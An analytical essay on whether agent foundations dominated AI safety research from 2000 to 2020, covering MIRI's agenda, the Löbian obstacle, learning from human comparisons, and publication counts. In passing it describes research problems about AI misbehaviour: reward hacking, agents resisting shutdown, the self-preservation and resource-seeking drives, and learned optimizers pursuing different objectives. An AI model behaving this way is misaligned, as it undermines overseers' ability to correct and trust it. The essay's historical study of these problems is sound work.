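# Did agent foundations dominate early AI safety? Visibility, research shares and later histories

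## AI safety research from 2000 to 2020

AI safety research aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Between 2000 and 2020 it grew from one small nonprofit and a few mailing lists into a field with teams at universities and leading AI companies. Many later accounts say that for most of this time the field consisted mainly of agent foundations, an abstract theory of idealised reasoning agents. People use this "dominance claim" to judge whether the early field foresaw today's AI. If those researchers mostly proved theorems about perfect reasoners, they may have prepared for machines quite unlike the neural networks that arrived.

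Agent foundations covers mathematical and philosophical questions such as how an ideal agent should choose between actions, or how it can reason about itself without contradiction. Its main center was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Writers usually contrast agent foundations with prosaic alignment, the researcher Paul Christiano's term for work on making AI safe on the assumption that people will build it with machine-learning methods they already know.

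### Agent foundations: how to trust a successor

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's research programme. They thought humans would probably build a generally intelligent system that would then improve itself or build something better, rather than design a superintelligent system directly. The safety of the final system would depend on how well the original system reasoned about its successor.

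Before the original agent, A, switches on its successor, B, it should establish that B will do nothing unsafe. If A could work out what B would do in every situation, B would be no smarter than A. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A therefore has to reason about B in the abstract and show that any action B takes will be safe, even though A cannot know which action B will take.

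Formal logic offers a clean setting in which to try this. Suppose that A and B both reason in the same formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and that each takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. A inspects B's design and concludes:

- If B takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.

What A needs is slightly different:

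- If B takes an action, then the action is safe.

To get from one to the other, A has to prove that whatever T proves safe is in fact safe. This looks harmless, since A relies on T for its own decisions anyway. It is the step that fails. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system of this kind can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for those sentences φ that it can already prove outright. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", the theorem is

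$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

So A can take the step only for actions that T already proves safe, but the point of building B was that A would not have to check B's actions one by one. A also cannot use a system that proves its own soundness for every sentence. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove the false sentence 0 = 1, and would be worthless. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Researchers at MIRI named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

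One easy way around this is for A to use a stronger system than B's, with an extra axiom stating that B's system is sound. A can then trust B, but B must use a weaker system than A's, B's own successor a weaker one still, and so on, which is the reverse of what self-improvement requires. According to the Alignment Forum post *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest of the other repairs lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point may put it off because it trusts its successor to press it, and the successor may do the same. MIRI wanted an agent that could approve successors like itself, or slightly better, indefinitely. The LessWrong entry *Tiling Agents* explains that such an agent is said to "tile" itself because the pattern repeats.

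An obvious objection is that no realistic AI will decide what to do by searching for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that practical agents would have to reason with probabilities, but replied that many of the same obstacles also arise in early attempts at probabilistic logic, and that the toy models had already produced partial solutions. This is a fair defence of the problem as mathematics, but it does not settle whether a trained neural network would ever approve its successor through anything like an explicit argument.

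The rest of the programme has the same character. In decision theory, one problem has an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, against an exact copy of itself. An agent using standard causal reasoning betrays its copy, although the copy is bound to make the same choice and both would do better by cooperating. Another topic is logical uncertainty. A reasoner may know exactly how a machine works and still be unable to say where a ball will come out of it, because the calculation is too long, and ordinary probability theory does not account for this kind of uncertainty. The remaining topics are how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it can learn what to value, and "corrigibility", or accepting correction. The standard toy problem for corrigibility is a shutdown button that the agent should neither press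 nor stop others from pressing.

Soares and Fallenstein argued for beginning with theory, even though they supposed the machines were decades away. They gave the example of an evolutionary algorithm used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulated test containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution. They concluded that good behaviour in tests would not be enough for a system cleverer than its testers, and that people would also need to understand precisely why the system should behave well. They compared the theory they wanted to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of an ideal chess player that searches the tree of possible moves. Nobody could build that player because the tree is far too large,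 but the description supplied the concepts that practical programs needed. They admitted that application has come before theory in many fields, but argued that this order is too risky for safety-critical systems.

### Prosaic alignment: learning from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed the difficulty of specifying rewards in machine learning at the time. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg. If the formula is only rough, the system may satisfy it without doing what people wanted.

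Their solution was to learn the reward from people's judgements. The system acts in its environment, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that would explain these choices. Meanwhile the system trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward, which yields new behaviour for people to compare. The predictor treats each choice as a matter of probability. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that it assigns to the two clips, then

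$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The researchers then adjusted the formula for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is random.

They tried the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors with no special knowledge read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then made several hundred to several thousand comparisons, at three to five seconds each. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback, the system learned most of the tasks without access to the true reward, and people had to judge less than one per cent of its behaviour. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task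 for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

Success in learning from human comparisons means training a system that does the task, rather than finding a proof, as with the Löbian obstacle. The method works when a person can recognise good behaviour on sight, but it rewards whatever looks better to that person. It gives no assurance about what the system will do in situations that nobody compared, the same worry that led Soares and Fallenstein to theory.

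However, "prosaic" does not mean "experimental". Christiano introduced the term in a November 2016 blog post that reports no experiment. The post, as quoted in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026), describes prosaic AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities) as AGI "which doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Christiano was arguing with two groups. Some people held that useful safety work had to wait until they knew what powerful AI would look like. Others, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that researchers first needed a deeper understanding of intelligence. The dispute was over what kind of machine researchers should plan for, and planning for neural networks can be theoretical work.

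### 2000 to 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. Until 2006, the institute stated on its tax forms that its mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' online chronology, *Timeline of AI safety*. MIRI thus began as a project to build advanced AI, though it later became known for urging caution about it. Yudkowsky's main early works, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), are design essays without theorems. The later essay holds that a powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agree. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*,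 point out that Yudkowsky meant it as a philosophy of design, not as a blueprint.

The other early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Bostrom had already published a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give an AI reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Both arguments treated advanced AI as a rational agent maximising a goal, as agent foundations later did. They gave reasons why it might be dangerous, but no technical programme for making it safe.

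Much of the discussion took place online. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Yudkowsky's essays there led to LessWrong, a community forum on reasoning and AI that opened in 2009. *What just happened? A Retrospective of AI Alignment*, the opening post of Ngo's series, traces LessWrong's early members to economics blogs and to transhumanist mailing lists, whose subscribers discussed using technology to go beyond human limits. People in this circle called themselves rationalists. Christiano, one of them, had been writing on LessWrong since 2010 and, by Ngo's account, was doing significant alignment work by 2013.

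MIRI's run of mathematical papers came late in the period. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote up the successor problem, and Christiano and co-authors published a result on how a probabilistic logic can refer to its own truth. A 2014 paper described programs that read each other's source code and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma once they can prove that the other will too. Soares and Fallenstein combined this work in a single agenda, then called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced on 23 December 2014. MIRI added "Agent Foundations" to the title in July 2016 to distinguish the agenda from another one it was starting. Describing everything from 2000 to 2014 as agent foundations therefore applies the name to a good deal of work that predates the programme and does not much resemble it.

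Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. It brought together the arguments for taking the risk seriously and reached readers far outside the forums, including Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Among other groups, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute started in the years before 2013, and Timelines dates the launch of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2013. The Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts, a forecasting project, followed in 2014.

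Academics outside this movement also worked on problems relevant to AI safety. Scholars of machine ethics held a symposium in 2005. In machine learning, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone trained systems on human feedback as early as 2009, and Christiano and colleagues list a series of such studies from 2011 and 2012 as forerunners of their own. Machine learning itself changed from 2012, as faster hardware made large neural networks practical. Within a few years, these networks were recognising images and playing Atari games at a human level.

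### 2015 to 2020

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". By mid-2016 about 8,600 people had signed it. The institute also ran a grants programme that was one of the first to fund academics for AI safety research. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, a research company with the stated aim of developing AI for everyone's benefit, and it soon had safety researchers. DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014, built up a safety team. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind worked on the human-comparison experiments.

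The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others there modelled a human and a robot as partners in a game in which the robot tries to serve the human's goals without initially knowing them. This work is mathematical and concerns an idealised agent, so it looks like agent foundations. Yet Christiano and colleagues describe their own method, which used contractors and Atari games, as a special case of it. A good deal of other research from these years is similarly hard to classify.

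The paper that did most to bring safety into ordinary machine learning appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Christiano was among them. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- It may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (side effects).
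- It may switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It may have to decide what counts as rubbish when it can only rarely ask anyone (scalable oversight).
- It may put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new ways to mop (unsafe exploration).
- It may carry habits that were harmless in an office onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments that a laboratory could run immediately. It called discussion of superintelligence unnecessary for this purpose and said that it could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Its survey of related efforts listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the "futurist community", and said that MIRI had studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" and had so far done little on modern machine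 learning. This description, by researchers who knew MIRI's work, shows that people already saw two styles of research in 2016. Christiano, however, wrote papers in both styles. He was finishing a doctorate in learning theory before going to OpenAI, where, according to Filan (2021), he eventually ran the language model alignment team.

MIRI also took up machine learning in its second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The paper surveyed eight research areas concerned with design principles that would keep learning systems in line with their operators' interests as those systems became more capable. MIRI meant to pursue this agenda alongside agent foundations, and work on agent foundations continued. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at the institute published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities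 to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. At the end of 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep new results private by default, so its published output after that date is a poor guide to its staff's work.

AI safety gained more funding and institutions from 2016, when the foundation Open Philanthropy made it a focus area. Ought, a laboratory that tested some of Christiano's ideas, and the online Alignment Forum both launched in 2018, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington, opened in 2019. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were asking how people could supervise a system whose work was too difficult for them to judge. Christiano proposed breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Geoffrey Irving proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Leike proposed using systems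 trained on human judgements to help people evaluate the next, more capable systems. All three proposals assumed familiar machine learning methods, and at first they were supported much more by argument than by experiment.

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Given a description of a task or a few examples, GPT-3 could answer questions, summarise a passage or do simple sums, though nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. Nobody had given it an explicit goal to maximise or a procedure for making decisions either. By then Christiano's team at OpenAI had extended the method of human comparisons from simulated robots to smaller models of the same family.

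## What "agent foundations dominated early AI safety" could mean

Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether agent foundations dominated early AI safety. One may be thinking of how many decision theory papers came out in 2018, and the other of whose essays drew people into the field in 2012. Nearly every word in the claim has more than one reasonable meaning, and evidence that settles the question under one meaning may be irrelevant under another.

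### Five senses of "dominated"

In its most literal sense, the claim is that most of the field's papers were on agent foundations. Testing it requires a list of those papers and a rule for deciding which of them count as agent foundations. A share well over half would confirm the claim, and a share of a tenth would refute it. A share in between could still support the weaker claim that agent foundations was the largest of several lines of work. In a field with six of them, a quarter of the papers might be enough. Unpublished research complicates the count. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the institute had been withholding a growing part of its results since early 2017. Those results may not have been on agent foundations, because over the same period MIRI was taking up research that relied much more on programming and experiments.

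A claim about "most people" is a claim about how researchers spent their working time. Testing it requires knowing what each person worked on each year, but staff lists mainly show who employed them. Issa Rice's *AI Watch*, an online database of people and organisations in AI safety, links Paul Christiano to nine organisations, including MIRI and OpenAI, but gives the subject of almost none of the positions it lists.

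Money raises a similar problem, since donations to MIRI don't equal spending on agent foundations. In 2017 MIRI raised nearly three times what it spent, and some of that spending went to other research. A useful comparison would need spending broken down by line of research, which few organisations publish.

"Most attention" refers to what people read and discussed. Forum posts, press coverage and newcomers' reading lists are all evidence, and the answer will depend on the venue. Agent foundations could have filled the Alignment Forum while hardly anyone at a machine-learning conference had heard of it. The subject of the attention also matters. In its review of 2017, MIRI listed coverage in *Vanity Fair* and *Wired*, and a group of essays on strategy and forecasting such as "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Someone could learn a good deal about MIRI's worries from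 all of these without learning anything about the Löbian obstacle.

Finally, "dominated" could mean that agent foundations had the most influence on what others studied, how they described it and who joined the field. Counting can't settle this, because it depends on what would have happened without agent foundations. Supporting evidence would be researchers elsewhere taking up its problems or saying that it brought them into the field. Evidence that they would have reached the same problems anyway would count against it.

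Even where two groups clearly share an idea, it can be hard to tell who influenced whom when their members discuss their work with each other. MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda, by Taylor and colleagues, includes a problem called inductive ambiguity identification, which is how to make a system notice that its training data do not settle a new case. Taylor and colleagues took the name from MIRI's 2014 agenda, and observed that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" posed the same underlying challenge under the heading of distributional change. The idea may have spread outwards from MIRI, but influence may also have run the other way, since they said that conversations with Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", had inspired some of their topics. When announcing the programme, MIRI (2016), in *A New MIRI Research Program with a Machine Learning Focus*, also thanked Dario Amodei and Chris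 Olah, two other co-authors of "Concrete Problems", for discussion.

A line of work can also have a small share of research and a large influence. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch scored ten areas of AI research on several measures. He rated agent foundations the most neglected in 2015, at nine out of ten, and the most educational for people thinking about existential risk, at eight. Critch had worked at MIRI and called the scores entirely subjective, so they are weak evidence about the field. They do show that an informed participant could consider agent foundations both far too small and unusually valuable for how people think.

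### "Early" and "AI safety"

The word "early" is awkward here because, by MIRI's own account, agent foundations became its focus about ten years after it turned to alignment. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes several changes in the institute's priorities. MIRI first set out to build advanced AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning. Agent foundations became its focus in 2013, and in 2017 its primary focus moved to a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions.

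On this account, agent foundations was MIRI's main research activity for about four years out of twenty-one, two before 2015 and two after. The work continued in 2017, when MIRI still called an expanded version of the agenda a major focus. But anyone who says agent foundations dominated all of 2000–2014 has to explain the dozen years when even MIRI was mostly doing something else. The same claim about 2015–2020 has to account for the new teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley. Dominating the field was also much easier in the first period, when a few papers a year could have been most of its technical output.

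Agent foundations arguably began in the 2000s, before it had a name. Burden and colleagues describe a turn in that decade from speculation about the future towards decision theory and Bayesianism, the view that a rational agent should hold beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence. This sounds like agent foundations, but they add that the turn mirrored a trend across AI research, so it hardly distinguishes one school from the rest of the field.

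"AI safety" has a narrow and a wide meaning too. Critch complained that people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum used "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" almost interchangeably. Critch defines existential safety as preventing risks comparable to human extinction, and AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, which includes the safety of self-driving cars. This wide sense also covers research on systems that keep working when their surroundings change, which companies have always had commercial reasons to fund.

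If the field includes all such research, the dominance claim is almost certainly wrong, partly because Soares and Fallenstein deliberately limited MIRI's agenda to topics that few others were studying. The work they left out would still count as part of the field. For example, they called program verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what it should, "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but they excluded it mainly because an active community was already working on it.

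The claim is more likely to hold under the narrow meaning, research motivated by catastrophic risk, but this meaning is harder to apply. It depends on why someone did the work, which researchers do not always state in their papers. Knox and Stone's experiments on training systems with human feedback would belong only to the wide field, while Christiano's later experiments would belong to both, although the techniques are closely related. "Concrete Problems" presented its research as useful against both short-term and long-term risks, so it would be hard to classify by a strict test of motive.

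The table lists the verdicts that seem likely from this history alone, before any counting. In the table, "agent foundations" means MIRI's 2014 agenda.

| "Dominated" means | Work on catastrophic risk, 2000–2014 | Work on catastrophic risk, 2015–2020 | All safety research, either period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers | Possible for 2013–14 | Doubtful | No |
| Most people | Possible for 2013–14 | Doubtful | No |
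| Most money | Possible for 2013–14 | Doubtful | No |
| Most attention | Possible on the forums from 2013 | Possible on the forums | No |
| Most influence | Open | Open | Unlikely |

### Narrow and broad definitions of agent foundations

Under a broader definition, some of the doubtful entries become open. The narrow definition is the 2014 agenda, which itself has a core and a periphery. Soares and Fallenstein divided it into three parts: designing agents that reliably pursue whatever goals they have, making agents tolerate their designers' mistakes, and specifying good goals. They called the first part "highly reliable agent designs" and divided it into four topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about smarter successors. People usually argue about this part. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful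 Path*, call it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

A chart in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the machine-learning agenda, matches the topics of MIRI's two agendas with those of "Concrete Problems". Most of the topics outside the core had a close counterpart in another agenda. For example, "domesticity" in the 2014 agenda corresponds roughly to avoiding side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. Within the core, realistic world-models overlapped with work on reward hacking, but decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about successors had no counterpart in the other two agendas. If every topic in the 2014 agenda counts as agent foundations, then so does work on avoiding side effects. So, arguably, do Christiano's experiments with Atari games, since the agenda also included learning what people value. A narrow definition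 that includes the standard example of prosaic alignment is not much use, so it is better to limit the definition to the four core topics.

The broad definition includes any theoretical or philosophical work on AI safety. Critch's definition, which falls in between, covers work on "fundamental definitions and theorems pertaining to the concept of agency", including game theory and the study of reasoners with limited computing power. Critch guessed that about half of the world's progress in this area happened at MIRI, and named Vincent Conitzer's group at Duke University and Joseph Halpern's at Cornell as the other main clusters. A broader definition therefore gives agent foundations a larger share of early AI safety work but ties it less closely to MIRI.

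Several well-known works are hard to classify. In the next table, the "Theoretical" column corresponds to the broad definition and the last column to the narrow one.

| Work | Theoretical | Done at MIRI | On a core topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's machine-learning agenda (2016) | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| MIRI's engineering-heavy research (from 2017) | Mostly no | Yes | No |
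| Christiano's early papers on logic | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Christiano's work on human comparisons (2017) | No | No | No |
| Stuart Armstrong's work on learning values | Yes | No | No |
| Agent incentives at DeepMind | Yes | No | No |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | Yes | No | No |
| "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) | Yes | Partly | No |
| Research on agency at Duke and Cornell | Yes | No | Partly |

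MIRI's machine-learning agenda is the most instructive case because it was theoretical research on the premise of prosaic alignment. Three people, half of MIRI's team, took it up in May 2016 to study what would follow if techniques like those of current machine learning led to AGI. Prosaic alignment, which Christiano named six months later, rests on the same assumption. Yet MIRI described the project as theoretical. One problem was how to give a system a hundred burritos as examples and have it make more without producing absurd ones, such as very small burritos that are cheap to make. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as the assurance that a system would make no significant mistakes at all after some period of learning. The work did not last long. MIRI reported in mid-2017 that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left, and later said that the problems had proved less tractable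 than those of its other agendas. Even so, a count that treats everything from MIRI in these years as agent foundations will be too high.

Christiano's research shows why one should classify papers rather than people. His work on logical uncertainty, which Soares and Fallenstein cite but judged not fully satisfactory as a solution, addressed one of the core topics and was agent foundations on any definition. Three years later, he worked on experiments with human comparisons, which were not agent foundations. His blog post on prosaic AGI, published in between, counts as agent foundations only on the broad definition, which therefore puts the founding document of prosaic alignment in the opposite camp.

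Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied how an AI could learn human values. In 2018 he and Sören Mindermann showed that observing people's behaviour is not enough to separate what they want from the mistakes they make, even if one prefers the simplest explanation. This is abstract work on idealised agents, and Rice also lists Armstrong as affiliated with MIRI. But the result is a problem for any plan to infer values from data, and people in machine learning had such plans as much as philosophers did.

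DeepMind's research on incentives is similar. Tom Everitt and colleagues drew diagrams of how an agent's decision affects the world and its reward, then used the diagrams alone to work out what the agent would gain by observing or controlling. Corrigibility, a topic in MIRI's 2014 agenda but not in its core, is motivated by the worry that an agent could have a reason to control its own off switch. Everitt also worked with Jan Leike on training systems with human judgements, so even one researcher's work at one company falls into both categories.

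Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the formal name of the Berkeley game between a human and a robot. Academics working within standard reinforcement learning developed it. In its review of 2017, MIRI counted Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", a paper on whether such a robot would accept correction, as part of its progress on agent foundations. The narrow definition excludes the model itself, which is odd if a paper about it counts, but the definition has to draw the line somewhere.

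"Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is harder still to classify, because the answer depends on which year's version of agent foundations one means. Training adjusts a neural network until it scores well on some objective. The paper considers the possibility that the resulting network itself searches for actions that serve a different objective. The two objectives might agree during training and diverge afterwards. The paper reports no experiments, and MIRI researchers helped write it, but its subject is what ordinary machine learning might produce. The topic was missing from the 2014 agenda. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant reorganised that agenda into four categories, one of which, subsystem alignment, was new and concerned this kind of problem. MIRI traced its interest in the problem to earlier posts by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Taylor. A later research plan, *My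 research agenda in agent foundations*, includes the question of how to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an optimizer.

There are enough of these cases to affect a count, and the choice of definition also affects what the count would mean. Papers on the core topics can support the complaint that the early field prepared for the wrong kind of machine. The broad definition also includes theoretical papers about how neural networks might go wrong, which can't support that complaint. Critics who use the broad definition to make the share large should not then describe everything in it as theorems about perfect reasoners.

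### The argument from visibility

One common reply to the dominance claim is that MIRI was simply easy to see. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. MIRI's work was unusually visible compared with other work on AI safety.
2. Observers infer the shares of different lines of work from what they see.
3. So observers overestimate MIRI's share.
4. So the dominance claim is exaggerated.

Premise 1 is about visibility per item, so testing it requires comparing the chance that an observer notices a given piece from MIRI with the chance for a comparable piece from elsewhere. Showing that people came across a lot of MIRI's work is not enough, because they would have done so without any bias if MIRI had produced most of the field's research. Forum archives, press coverage and reading lists can help with the comparison, but only alongside a fairly complete list of the field's research. The premise may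 also hold in some years and not others, since a result that MIRI kept private after 2017 was less visible than almost anything that came out of a university.

Premise 2 is about how the people who make the claim came to believe it. Someone who learned about the period by reading old LessWrong posts probably inferred the shares from those posts. A researcher who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and knew most of the people in the field had better information, and may have corrected for MIRI's prominence without thinking about it. Evidence on this point would come from interviews or from the reasons authors give in their histories, not from counts of papers.

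Step 3 follows only if the observers do not correct for what they missed. Comparing people's beliefs about the shares with the counts would test it directly. The next step does not follow from step 3 alone, because step 3 is about MIRI and the dominance claim is about agent foundations. An observer who mostly saw Yudkowsky's essays on the dangers of AI might overestimate MIRI's importance but have no view on how much work went into decision theory. One also has to show that observers took MIRI's visible work to be agent foundations, or that most of it was.

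Even with that gap closed, step 4 needs a figure for the real share. Suppose observers estimate agent foundations' share at 80 per cent when it was really 60. They have overestimated it, but agent foundations still made up most of the field. The argument shows at most that people have a poor reason for their belief, which could still be true. Only the counts of papers, people and money can show that the real share was too small to call dominant.

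The argument so far assumes that "dominated" refers to shares of research. If it means that agent foundations received the most attention, premise 1 is evidence for the claim. If it means influence, the last step fails for a different reason, because people can overestimate how many researchers worked on something without being wrong about how much it affected everyone else. Visibility can help a small body of work affect a large field, but it is not sufficient, since people can see a programme and ignore it. They can also react against it, which is still a form of influence. Christiano's case for prosaic alignment, for example, was partly an answer to MIRI. Defenders of the dominance claim can therefore accept every count that goes against them and argue that agent foundations dominated in influence, but they would have to give up the conclusion that most researchers of the period spent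 it on agent foundations.

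## What the counts of publications show

Nobody appears to have counted the period's papers on agent foundations directly. The two largest collections of AI safety research from these years use other categories, so any figure involves some inference, and it depends heavily on whether forum posts count as publications. Agent foundations was almost certainly a minority of formal papers from 2016 to 2020. If posts are included, the largest category was conceptual work, which is somewhat broader than agent foundations and made up about three in ten items.

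### Formal papers from 2016 to 2020

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did). They wanted to help donors compare organisations and to give later reviewers something to build on. They tried to include nearly all formal research since 2016 from 17 organisations that worked at least partly on AI safety, among them MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. This part of the database has about 360 items. Formal research here includes journal articles, conference papers, books, reports and unreviewed manuscripts, but not blog or forum posts. The database also has about 570 other items, including older papers, posts and work from elsewhere, which Riedel and Deibel collected less thoroughly and mostly left out of their analysis.

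Riedel and Deibel counted a paper only if it was motivated by the problem of making transformative AI turn out well and contributed something of substance. It did not have to mention transformative AI, because some researchers worked in places where that would have seemed too strange. They left out any paper that someone would probably have written even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. These criteria are close to the narrow meaning of "AI safety", under which the dominance claim is most likely to be true. They conceded that judging motives is subjective.

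They sorted papers into only two subjects. "Technical safety" concerns the design and understanding of AI systems. It includes agent foundations, decision theory and logical uncertainty, along with robustness, verification and most other alignment research. "Meta safety" covers forecasting, governance and strategy. They listed finer categories as a future improvement. The table gives their counts of technical work for the two years they discussed in detail.

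| Technical safety items | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal papers from anywhere | 92 | 82 |
| Formal papers plus posts and other web pages | 125 | 161 |

The database has no separate count for agent foundations, but its figures can be used to set an upper limit on MIRI's share. Riedel and Deibel name the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical safety. Credit for each paper is divided equally among the organisations involved, so the organisations' shares add up to 100 per cent. Each of those four has at least as large a share as MIRI, so MIRI's can be at most 20 per cent. The true figure must be lower, because twelve more organisations also share the total.

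Researchers outside MIRI also worked on agent foundations. But even if MIRI had produced a fifth of the papers, all on agent foundations, more than a third of everyone else's papers would also have had to be on it for the subject to make up half of the total. That is hard to believe of the core topics, since three of the four largest contributors did much of their work in machine learning. It is easier to believe on the broad definition, and this database is not enough to tell whether it did.

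The rules for inclusion, if anything, favoured agent foundations. Riedel and Deibel generally accepted articles on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI and generally rejected articles on the safety of self-driving cars. They counted philosophy as technical if it bore directly on the design of AI, such as work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. They also leaned towards including more speculative papers. If agent foundations is a minority under these rules, stricter treatment of theory would make its share even smaller.

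However, the database records what was formally published and when, which in MIRI's case differed a good deal from what people there were working on. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results by default, and the only formal papers from 2020 that the database credits to it had first appeared as manuscripts several years earlier. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, had been available since at least 2017 but counts as a 2020 paper because Riedel and Deibel dated articles by formal publication.

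The 2020 figures are doubtful for another reason. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell by almost a third, with declines at all four of the largest contributors. Most of the fall was in conference papers, but conference papers on governance and strategy increased, so the pandemic is not an obvious explanation. Riedel and Deibel suspected that they had missed recent work, since organisations are slow to list their own papers and review articles can only cite what already exists. They could not explain why this would affect only technical papers, and they warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. The upper limit on MIRI's share is still fairly reliable, because it depends on a ranking over five years and the missing papers seem to have come largely from the organisations that were already ahead.

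They also collected citation counts, but noted that papers on the borderline of the field, such as those on self-driving cars or on interpreting neural networks, have wider audiences and can dominate a ranking by citations. A decision theorist writing for a few dozen colleagues will be cited less, so counting citations would make agent foundations look smaller than counting papers does.

### The dispute over motives

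Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", commented under the announcement that the database was biased towards certain organisations. It included AugMix, a paper by the doctoral student Dan Hendrycks and others on making image classifiers more robust. It omitted another paper Hendrycks published the same year on a similar subject, which had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the list for 2019. Steinhardt said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought the bias most affected junior researchers, who often have no safety organisation supporting them.

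His other example was verification of neural networks, which means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. The database had a paper on this by Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang, but not the closely related papers from Zico Kolter's group.

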